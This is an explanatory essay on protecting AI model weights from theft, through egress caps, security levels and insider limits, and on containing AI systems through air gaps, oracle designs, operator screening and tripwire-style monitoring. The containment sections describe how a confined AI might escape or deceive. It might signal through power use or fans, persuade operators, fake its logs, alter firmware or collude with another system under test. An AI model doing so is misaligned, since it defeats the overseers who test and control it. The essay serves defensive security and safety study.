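Whoever copies a model's weights gets most of what the developer paid for. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief skips that expense. To use the stolen file, they need computers to run it on and the model's architecture, the plan of its calculations, which RAND thinks they might work out from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and a thousand of them make about 750 words.)

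According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many of a model's safeguards are also in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

Model weights are harder to steal than most secrets because they are so large. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, but not a terabyte of numbers. Most people who work with the weights also don't need to read them. A researcher can put questions to a model and study the answers without having a copy of the file, so the developer can let people use the weights in ways that make copying difficult.

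### RAND's attack list and five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. They range from stolen passwords and unpatched software to armed break-in and military takeover, and include bribery, tampering by suppliers and "digital access to air-gapped networks". RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets. It warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. For instance, good network security is little help if somebody has left a less protected copy of the weights on another server.

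RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the kind of attacker a system at each level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | How the weights are kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls and a log of who used the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops, with checks on copies |
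| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies, which staff use through a copy-resistant interface, under an output cap or on an isolated network |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate machines with a few controlled connections and a hardware cap on all output |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that runs the model but can't release it |

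Network isolation is optional at SL3, partial at SL4 and close to complete at SL5. Even at SL5, RAND combines isolation with other defences, asking for eight independent layers, each of which should hold if all the others fail. In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts largely agreed only about SL1 and SL2. Some thought that SL3's measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore more useful as a shared vocabulary than as a measure of how secure a laboratory is.

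### What a cap on egress achieves

A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits, and dividing that by a connection's speed gives the time needed to copy the model out. The table also shows two smaller sizes, because a thief may not need the whole file.

| Outgoing speed | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days | 9 days |
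| 1,000 bits a second | 254 years | 63 years | 25 years |

A cap on egress therefore gives part of an air gap's benefit. Even if attackers get in with a zero-day, the file still has to leave at the permitted speed. At a megabit a second, the defenders have three months to notice the theft of a terabyte. At 1,000 bits a second, the model would be obsolete long before the thief had it. That rate still allows about 20 words of plain text a second, so people outside can keep getting results, which a full air gap would prevent.

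The cap needs to be in hardware, since attackers who control the software could raise a software limit. RAND suggests cables that can carry only so much data. Its example for SL4 is a total output of no more than 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13,000 bits a second, and a full copy would take 20 years. One of RAND's options at SL3 is to let researchers run any code on the weights inside a secure environment whose output stays below 1% a year. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful and hardly disruptive to legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive.

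Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began using egress limits in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists them among the company's new measures, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic described the limits as preliminary. Its systems can block traffic when unusually heavy network use suggests that somebody is copying the weights, so the limits also act partly as a tripwire. The company expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before being caught, so they were presumably not that low in 2025. It gave no figures. It also reported that the limits had the side benefit of making staff find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

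### Where the arithmetic weakens

Compression is the most obvious problem. Developers often store each weight as 16 bits, but RAND notes that models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, so the thief of a terabyte model may need only 250 gigabytes. Many large models also consist of partly separate sections called experts, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the original file. On that assumption, the 5% cap holds a thief off for two years rather than 20.

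*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies the same weakness. Besides egress limits, it considers making the weights harder to compress and adding hidden marks to help identify a stolen copy. Its results also suggest that theft becomes much easier when a model handles images or other data besides text, because the servers then need much faster connections.

Small leaks can also add up. RAND suggests a monthly output quota of one gigabyte for each approved researcher. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte. But RAND's example allows 50 such accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them could remove a terabyte in 20 months, or a 4-bit copy of the weights in five months. A limit on total output is therefore safer than a limit on each user.

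RAND's own total for a completely isolated SL5 network is 50 gigabytes a month across all routes, which gives the same theft times of 20 months and five months. That total is too high to protect the weights of a terabyte model by itself. The main protection at SL5 is the rule that data should leave rarely, and only after several people have reviewed and approved it.

A network cap also does not prevent the theft of a disk. Encrypting the disk helps, but the defender must then guard the key too. The cap does not protect the key, which is short enough to leak through even a slow covert channel.

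RAND also concedes that rate limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

### The top level since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has tried to make RAND's top security level, SL5, something a laboratory could build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI laboratories, chip makers, data centre operators and national security officials among the participants. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the group's leaders, said it aimed to make SL5 an option for US laboratories within three years.

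In March 2026 the group published a first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because a laboratory can't add them quickly once it needs them.

Their design keeps all work on protected models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building and running only approved software. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, even for the rest of the isolated network. To stay under this cap, staff can process results inside the enclave and send out only what others need, for example by removing the model's chain of thought from its answers. The draft acknowledges that the cap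 works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it.

Thiergart and colleagues call the outer network air-gapped, but it may include several sites joined by encrypted lines. Those lines run through the outside world, so such a network would not be air-gapped under the strict definition. They require two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each line, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic, but they leave open whether any long-distance line can withstand a state attacker. Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed a direct network connection, and larger transfers between them must go on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which their draft lists as a major unsolved problem.

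Government standards are less advanced. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, analyses threats to AI data centres and gives basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, connects the draft to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres.

### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic's public commitments are well below SL5. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which requires the company to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal the weights. Anthropic aimed the measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which is roughly the range of RAND's SL3. ASL-3 matches SL3 less closely on insiders. The standard at first explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, but Anthropic widened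 that exclusion in 2025.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version keeps the ASL-3 measures for all models and recommends RAND's SL4 for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone, so it has not promised to reach SL4 if competitors don't.

Outsiders can't check much of this. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details, partly to avoid helping attackers. That reason is sensible, but the omissions prevent outsiders from comparing the company's egress limits with RAND's 5%.

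### Public services and disconnected government systems

A model that serves the public can't be air-gapped, because it has to receive questions and return answers. A strict egress cap can't protect it either. If a million people are each receiving 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, the service sends out 1.6 gigabits a second. At that speed, sending out a terabyte would take less than an hour and a half.

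A thief who already controlled the servers might try to hide the weights in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that the answers come from the model, so that a covert theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

RAND's preferred solution is a device based on the hardware security modules that protect signing keys. These modules sign files for anyone with permission but never reveal the key. The equivalent for AI would answer questions and allow limited further training but could not output the weights. RAND knew of no working example in 2024. Meanwhile, a developer can isolate the copies it uses for storage, training and research, but the public-facing copy remains the easiest to reach over a network.

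Some governments run models on disconnected systems. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg it had put GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. The company said the model could read files but didn't learn from them, and that about 10,000 people could in theory have access. In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, installed OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer and moved the machine to a classified network. Agencies isolate such systems mainly to protect their own secrets, but the isolation also blocks remote theft of the weights. But each new site adds a copy of the weights and another group of people with physical access to it.

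RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a purpose-built version, a data centre divided into strictly separate parts linked by data diodes. RAND believes organisations could build one now with proven technology. Users would have to accept limited connections, software that rarely changes and restricted entry to the building, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company selling a chatbot could not accept those terms, but an intelligence analyst may do so in return for a model that can read secret files.

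### Insiders, suppliers and copying through answers

Isolation inside the developers' own systems would not have prevented the known leaks of leading models, because the companies had already given the weights to outsiders. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and they appeared online soon afterwards. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a compressed version of a model had leaked, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

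RAND's experts estimated a 60–80% chance that a standard state operation could use bribery to get closer to the weights, and a more than 80% chance for a top-priority one. The estimates are for an average technology company with only basic security, so the chance should be lower at a well-guarded laboratory. They are also rough averages of the experts' opinions, which differed more on bribery and blackmail than on ordinary hacking.

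Limiting access is the main defence. At SL3, RAND would allow at most 50 people to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and only 20 to make copies. Some of its experts wanted the total number with access to be in the low tens, while others thought such a cut was neither necessary nor feasible. At SL4, guards and digital systems should prevent even two people acting together from reaching the machines without further approval. Thiergart and colleagues would also vet staff more deeply as their access increases, but they doubt that a private company's checks can match a government's.

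Suppliers can undermine these protections before the isolated network is running. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass every other security mechanism. Few companies can produce advanced AI chips, so a laboratory can't easily avoid this risk by making its own. Software poses a similar problem, and RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review because they depend on so much other software.

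A rival may also not need the weights if it can steal algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI models better. RAND has extended its security levels to cover these insights. They are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so they are much harder to contain than weights. An egress cap is almost no help, since a useful technique may fit on a page.

Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In 2023, for example, Microsoft researchers trained a much smaller model, Orca, on explanations written by GPT-4. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but making it requires no access to the weights or the building. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about four gigabytes, or 0.4% of a one-terabyte model, which would fit under even the 1% annual cap. RAND therefore suggests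 limiting how much each account can ask and looking for suspicious patterns of questions. These patterns are harder to detect when an attacker uses many accounts, so RAND also wants developers to look for them across all users.

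## Isolation as a way of containing the AI itself

Isolation can also protect the outside world from the model. A system with no connection to the outside can't send an email, break into a server or copy itself to another computer, whatever its goals or hacking ability, so its developers don't have to determine beforehand whether it is safe. It can affect the outside world only through people, and only as fast as they act on what it tells them. An agent on the internet, by contrast, might take hundreds of actions before anyone reads its log.

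Babcock and colleagues regard containment as a way of testing a system that nobody fully understands yet, not as a long-term solution. They hope developers will eventually build systems safe enough to need no container, though probably not on the first try. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) also had the limited aim of delaying possible harm from a superintelligent system while people benefited from it. IAI's *The AI containment problem* calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and aims only to give researchers a little more time.

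A model with no output at all is about as safe as a model can be, but it provides no benefit, and nobody could even tell whether it worked. A useful system has to produce output, which can affect the world through the people who receive it.

### What still crosses a perfect gap

Even an air gap with no forgotten cables or radio leaks lets the AI's answers through. A company might ask an isolated model whether a chemical process is safe, then build the plant. If the answer is wrong, by accident or otherwise, people cause the harm themselves, outside the gap. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that people who only put questions to an AI are still vulnerable to traps, to social engineering (tricking or persuading someone into helping) and to becoming dependent on it. People can become dependent even on a system that isn't hostile, because after a thousand good answers few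 would check the next one carefully.

Code and designs are riskier because people sometimes use them without understanding them. A programmer may ask the model to repair a payment system, carry the new code out on a drive and install it on a connected server. The code then has the same access as the server, so the air gap has delayed the model's influence only briefly. Reviewers can read the code before it is installed, but a thorough review may take longer than writing the code by hand.

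An agent working on a hard problem might also reasonably request another dataset, a software package or a longer run, and its operators will want to help because they set the problem. Babcock and colleagues warn that the action that releases an AI may look harmless or unrelated, especially to someone who doesn't realise what plugging in a device can do. Developers may also compromise the isolation without being asked. In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues expected some to create unintended connections to an air-gapped system while working around technical problems.

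An isolated system can also release information through channels that weren't meant for output. Babcock and colleagues suggest that a system could shape a graph of its power use by adjusting its calculations, or hide a message in an image. IAI's example is a cooling fan that signals in Morse code. Laboratory tests found most such channels slow and short-ranged, but even a slow channel could carry a short message to a person. Babcock and colleagues would handle even log files and performance figures with great care if the system were sufficiently clever.

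Isolation also can't remove what the system already knows. Babcock and colleagues would keep books on psychology, negotiation and computer security away from a confined AI, since they might help it escape. They saw that this conflicts with teaching an AI what people value, which requires it to study people. The idea was realistic for the game-playing programs of 2017, but today's language models learn from a large part of the public web before anyone isolates them. Leaving out everything about people and computers would make them much less useful.

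### Narrowing the output

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines the Oracle AI, a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions. It could recommend a flight but not book one. This restriction matters little in mathematics, where the answer may be all that anyone wants, but it makes the system far less useful for work that needs live information or many quick exchanges with the outside, such as running a warehouse.

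Armstrong and his co-authors found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls oracles strictly safer than general AIs, though "not particularly safe". The comparison seems right if people treat both with the same caution, since an unrestricted system could give the same answers and also do other things. But people may trust an oracle's answers more readily because it is confined.

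Yampolskiy went further and restricted the questions. He calls a question safe if a person could find the answer without the AI. His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, each of which would take three years to develop and test. If the first fails, the second will still provide the cure three years later. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. The answer fits in one bit, a single yes or no, which leaves hardly any room for a hidden message.

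In this example, a scientist who tosses a coin gets the cure after three years half the time and after six years otherwise, or four and a half years on average. A reliable AI reduces the average to three years. A malicious AI that always names the wrong cure raises it to six, which is no worse than an unlucky toss. The scientist still tests each cure, so trusting the AI can waste time but can't put an untested drug on the market.

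Limiting the output to a few bits also lets people prepare for every message the system could send. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different messages, and a committee could decide in advance what to do about each of them. Twenty answers allow about a million, and a page of text allows more than anyone could list.

Few important questions pass Yampolskiy's test. People must already have narrowed the problem to a few options, each of which they could investigate themselves, and he suggests that a group of experts review each question. This rules out asking for a cure nobody has thought of, which is the sort of thing people would most want from a very capable system. The one-bit limit may not last either. If the AI picks the better cure ten times in a row, the scientists will be tempted to ask for an explanation, which would take more than one bit.

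*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes two designs. The low-bandwidth oracle limits how much information an answer can contain, much as Yampolskiy's proposal does. The counterfactual oracle is meant to remove the motive for manipulation, so it can give longer answers. After it writes an answer, a random event decides whether anyone sees it. Usually people read the answer, and the system receives no reward. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and a program later scores it against what happened, and that score is the system's reward. The system therefore does best by answering as if nobody will read it, and it gains nothing by persuading a reader.

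The counterfactual oracle suits questions whose answers a program can score automatically, such as next month's copper price, much better than tasks such as designing a bridge. It also predicts what would happen if nobody read the prediction, so its forecast of a bank run may be wrong once the bank's customers have seen it. A one-bit limit holds regardless of the system's goals, but this design depends on training having produced a system whose only goal is the reward.

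### Operators and persuasion

Another approach is to restrict who receives the output. Babcock and colleagues propose screening and training the few people who deal directly with the AI, adding independent live supervision, and testing the supervisors with varied drills. This limits access, because a laboratory with hundreds of researchers can't put all their questions through four trusted people without a long queue.

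Screening can find spies, debts and perhaps extreme views, but it is less clear whether it can find people who are hard to persuade. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used a role-playing game to try to show how difficult it might be to resist an AI's persuasion. He played a confined AI, and another person played its gatekeeper. Babcock and colleagues note that he talked some gatekeepers into letting him out even though they had money at stake, and that other people repeated the result.

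A page on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, lists five games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him and had to listen for at least two hours, while Corwin approached his own subjects and set no time limit. The person playing the AI didn't always win, according to LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*. Yudkowsky's conversations remain unpublished, so outsiders can't check what persuaded his gatekeepers. The games are anecdotal, and no AI took part in them. They suggest that some people who expect to hold firm will give in, but they can't show how often a professional operator would.

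*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) provides better evidence on persuasion. It reports four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

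The AI systems moved opinion about 13 points more than the control chat did. The table shows the effect of each group of human persuaders, also relative to the control chat.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | Lead of the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
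| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and helped choose the topics. Forty-three of them came back for another eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

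The AI's advantage in persuading people seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

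Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

This is only indirect evidence about trained operators. The participants were paid volunteers who risked at most a pound, in conversations that typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes. An operator knows that the speaker is an AI, has a rule to follow and may lose their job for breaking it. Changing someone's view of a policy is much easier than getting them to connect a cable they have promised never to connect. The study trained people to persuade, but none of its participants were trained to resist persuasion, so it can't show how well such training would work.

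Other differences make the operator's position worse. An operator may work with the same system every day for a year, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. The operator may also have good reason to trust a system that is usually right. Expertise might help less than a laboratory would hope, since the AI's lead was still 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less. A single lapse by one operator may also be enough to break containment, so an average shift in opinion is a poor measure of the risk.

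The slowed-down AI suggests limiting how much an operator reads in one sitting. An egress cap for protecting weights is far too loose for this, since even 1,000 bits a second would let text out more than 30 times as fast as the slowed-down AI wrote it. Carrying printed answers out by hand adds delay, but a printout can still be very long. Hackenburg and colleagues restricted speed and length together, so they can't separate the two effects, though the link with the number of claims suggests that length matters more. Even with both limits, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, so a developer would also want operators who can't open the gap by themselves, however convinced they are.

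### Light, medium and heavy containment

Each of these restrictions makes the system less useful, and Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they burden the developer. The table combines their two papers.

| Level | Cost to the developer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, comparable to adopting a software library | Sandboxes, virtual machines, firewalls, an off-button within reach |
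| Medium | Noticeably slower or harder work, but costs of the same order of magnitude | Specialised hardware, independent live supervision, keeping the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | Severe limits on speed, development or usefulness | A handful of yes-or-no answers, calculations on data that stays encrypted throughout, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

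Babcock and colleagues reserve the heavy level for measures that should, in theory, hold even against a superintelligent system. They expect competition to rule these measures out, because any developer who adopted them would fall behind, but they think responsible developers might accept medium measures for a system they believed was close to human ability. They doubt that light measures would be enough for systems that have shown they can improve themselves.

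Babcock and colleagues don't assign the air gap to a level. It might be a medium measure for a small team with one machine, but it is probably close to heavy for a company whose staff run experiments all day from several sites. OpenAI's stricter controls of 2026 were already burdensome, though as the company has described them, they don't include a physical gap.

Light measures also weaken as models improve, since most of them are software and a better hacker finds more of the flaws. Testers can measure hacking skill on a network range, a practice network where a model has to move from machine to machine to reach a target. The UK AI Security Institute's range results from 2026 suggest that sandboxes face stronger attackers each year. This evidence is indirect, because moving through a network differs from escaping a sandbox. But both require finding and using software flaws, so a sandbox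 that held last year's model may not hold its successor.

Those results don't apply to a true physical gap, which has no network path for an attacker to follow. On a range, some path leads to the target, and a more skilled attacker is more likely to get through. But even a model that completes every step on the range can't send a message across a physical gap. Its skill could still help it take over machines on its own side or tamper with files that people later carry out. Physical separation therefore becomes more valuable relative to software barriers as models get better at hacking.

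### What the gap leaves unprotected inside

Babcock and colleagues object to relying on an air gap because a system could take over nearby machines. Developers isolate a system partly to test whether it is safe, but an air gap does not make the test results trustworthy. A system that controls its own log files could fake a record of good behaviour. One that alters the firmware, the basic software built into a device, could leave something behind that affects the next test. Two systems under test on the same hardware might also find a way to communicate.

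Disconnection can't provide four things that Babcock and colleagues want from a container: accurate logs, protected checks, repeatable tests, and a way to restore the hardware to a clean state after a test. Getting the same result when they rerun a test with the same inputs helps developers study suspicious behaviour.

Defenders of air gaps reply that nobody competent would rely on one alone. Babcock and colleagues list physical isolation first among five kinds of barrier, which also include virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes, and recommend combining as many kinds as is feasible. Turchin (2021) reaches a similar view by comparing AI confinement with the safety engineering of nuclear power plants. He considers confinement a poor solution by itself, but thinks it could stop some treacherous systems as an additional measure within several levels of defence.

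This reply answers the objection only if the other layers exist and work. An air gap may make one of them, monitoring, harder to build. The AI may be able to reach a monitoring computer inside the gap, while a computer outside needs something to carry the logs across, which creates another channel out. A data diode pointing outward would let the monitor receive records that the AI can't later erase, but it couldn't ensure that the records were true when they were written. That would require the software or hardware that produces them to be out of the AI's control from the start.

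## How tripwires work in computer security, and why many alarms are false

One of the best-known tripwires in computer security is a program called Tripwire, which checks whether files have changed. It was released for free in November 1992. Intruders had repeatedly broken into machines on the internet, and administrators had struggled to find all the hidden ways back in that the intruders left behind. Later tools also monitor how people behave, or detect when someone touches bait.

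### Checking files for changes

An administrator gives Tripwire a list of files and the properties of each that should stay the same. On a machine believed to be clean, Tripwire then calculates and stores a hash of each listed file. A hash is a fixed-length number calculated from the file's entire contents, and changing even one letter almost always gives a different number. At each later check, often once a day, Tripwire recalculates the hashes, compares them with the stored ones and lists any files added, deleted or changed.

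Comparing file sizes and dates would be simpler than comparing hashes, but an intruder with full control of a machine can alter a file without changing either. Short hashes aren't much better. Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, report that an ordinary workstation could make an altered file match a 16-bit hash in 0.42 seconds and a 32-bit hash in four hours. They also used 130 workstations to search for a match to a 128-bit hash for several weeks and found none.

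An intruder who can edit the stored hashes can hide any change, so Kim and Spafford recommend keeping them on a disk that the machine can read but not write to. Ordinary logs often lack this protection. *Monitoring File System Integrity with Tripwire* gives the example of Ellen, an administrator of 50 machines who sees that someone used the all-powerful "root" account at 3 am. The intruder deleted the activity records before logging out. Hashes on a write-protected disk would at least have let her find out which files had changed.

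Most files on a working computer are supposed to change, and a report that lists thousands of harmless edits can hide the one that matters. Tripwire therefore lets the administrator choose in advance which changes it reports. Even so, while some users told Kim and Spafford that it had helped them catch intruders, others had caught colleagues making unannounced updates, and at least one had found a failing disk. Tripwire had correctly detected a changed file each time, but someone still had to find out why it had changed.

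Tripwire misses anything that doesn't change the monitored files. Malicious code may run only in the computer's memory, and a thief can copy a file without changing its contents. A hash of a model's weights would therefore reveal sabotage but not theft. Tripwire also can't detect malware that was already there when it calculated the first hashes, so it is little help against a supplier who delivers a tampered machine.

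### Learning what is normal

Anomaly detection looks for unusual behaviour instead of altered files. *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (Denning, 1987) describes a system that reads a computer's audit records, which log who did what and when. From these it builds a statistical profile of how each user normally works with each file, program or device, and it reports new records that don't fit the profile. The method relies on the hypothesis that people who break into or abuse a system use it in abnormal ways.

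A simple version needs only an average and a standard deviation, which measures how much a quantity usually varies. Suppose a clerk opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the alarm goes off at four standard deviations from the average. Opening 60 files in a day would not set off the alarm, but opening 300 would.

The rate of false alarms then depends on how regular people's behavior is. If the clerk's daily totals follow a bell curve, a harmless day sets off the alarm about once in 16,000 days. But deadlines and holidays can disrupt that pattern, and without the bell curve the only guarantee is Chebyshev's inequality, a general theorem that limits false alarms to one day in 16. A company with 1,000 such clerks would get about one false alarm every 16 days in the first case and as many as 62 a day in the second.

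Anomaly detection is attractive because it can catch attacks nobody has seen before. It can do this because its designers choose only what to measure, not which events to look for. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) contrasts it with signature detection, which looks for known patterns of attack, as much antivirus software does. In a large test funded by the US military, signature detectors did much worse on attacks that were new to them.

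An anomaly detector may also catch an employee who misuses access that the rules allow, or a thief using a stolen password, because the thief probably won't behave like the password's owner. It will miss an attacker whose behaviour looks ordinary. Axelsson also warns that an attacker may be able to train a self-learning system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

### Planting decoys

In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, discovered an intruder who kept searching for military secrets. Stoll wanted him to stay connected long enough for the telephone companies to trace the call, so he wrote bogus files about a missile-defence project. The intruder stayed to read them, and the trace led to Hanover in West Germany. Some months later, a stranger in Pittsburgh sent a letter asking for documents that only the bogus files mentioned.

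A decoy is a simple device that raises an alarm at any attempt to open or use something on a secret list of fakes. The fake, which security staff call a honeytoken, might be a made-up customer in a database or a password that opens nothing. Kim and Spafford suggest "trap files" that nobody has a reason to read, so a change in the date of last access shows that someone has read one. These files were the original reason for the name Tripwire.

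Decoys can also reveal the theft of passwords, which is otherwise hard to notice. A well-run website stores only hashes of its users' passwords. A thief who copies the list can hash guesses on another computer until one matches, then log in as an ordinary user. Yahoo announced in December 2016 that somebody had stolen the details of a billion accounts in 2013, and later raised the number to all three billion.

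*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposes storing 20 password hashes for each user, 19 of which belong to fake passwords called honeywords. The user knows only the real password. A separate, well-protected computer called the "honeychecker" stores one number per user, the position of the real password in the list. If someone logs in with the password in position 7 when the real one is in position 13, the honeychecker raises an alarm.

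If the 20 passwords look equally plausible, a thief who has cracked all of them has a 5% chance of choosing the real one and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. Real passwords are often easier to pick out, because people use birthdays and pets' names. But Juels and Rivest think that even a 25% chance of catching each attempt could expose a thief who tries many accounts. If the attempts are independent, a thief who tries ten accounts at those odds has a 94% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

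The honeychecker is also a good model for protecting an alarm. It accepts only two commands, one to record a position and one to check it, so there is little for an attacker to exploit. It can run on a different operating system under different administrators. A thief who reads its records learns which passwords are real, but the website is then no worse off than if it had never used honeywords.

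The main weakness of a decoy is that it works only if an intruder touches it. An intruder who already knows where the valuable files are can go straight to them, and one who can recognise decoys can avoid them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Axelsson begins with a medical example in which a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. In a population of a million, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 sick people, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

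Computer alarms work the same way. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all events that are harmful. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of harmful events that set off the alarm, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that do so. Out of *N* events, *N·b* are harmful and cause *N·d·b* true alarms. The other *N·(1 − b)* are harmless and cause *N·f·(1 − b)* false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels *N* and gives the chance that an alarm is real:

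P(harm | alarm) = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

The table describes a hypothetical network with a million events a day, ten of them harmful, and a detector that catches 99% of the harmful ones. Only the false-alarm rate changes.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10 | 100 | 9% |
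| 1 in 100,000 | About 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 10 | 1 | 91% |

Suppose a system logs a million events a day, ten of them harmful. If a detector catches 99% of the harmful events and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones, about 99 of every 100 alarms it raises are false. Improving its detection rate to 100% would add one true alarm every ten days and would not reduce the false ones. A detector that missed half of the harmful events but wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless ones would raise about five true alarms and ten false ones a day, and its operators would probably take it much more seriously. As a rule of thumb, at least half the alarms are real only if the false-alarm rate is about as low as the base rate (the share of events that are harmful) or lower.

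Axelsson's example is a small site with a few dozen computers and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The computers produce a million audit records a day, which Axelsson groups into 100,000 events, and he assumes that two of these are intrusions. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms are real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are, and Axelsson expects that people would no longer care when an alarm went off.

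He could find no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested to him that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false. This evidence is indirect, but people who have checked 50 false alarms in a row will probably check the next one less carefully.

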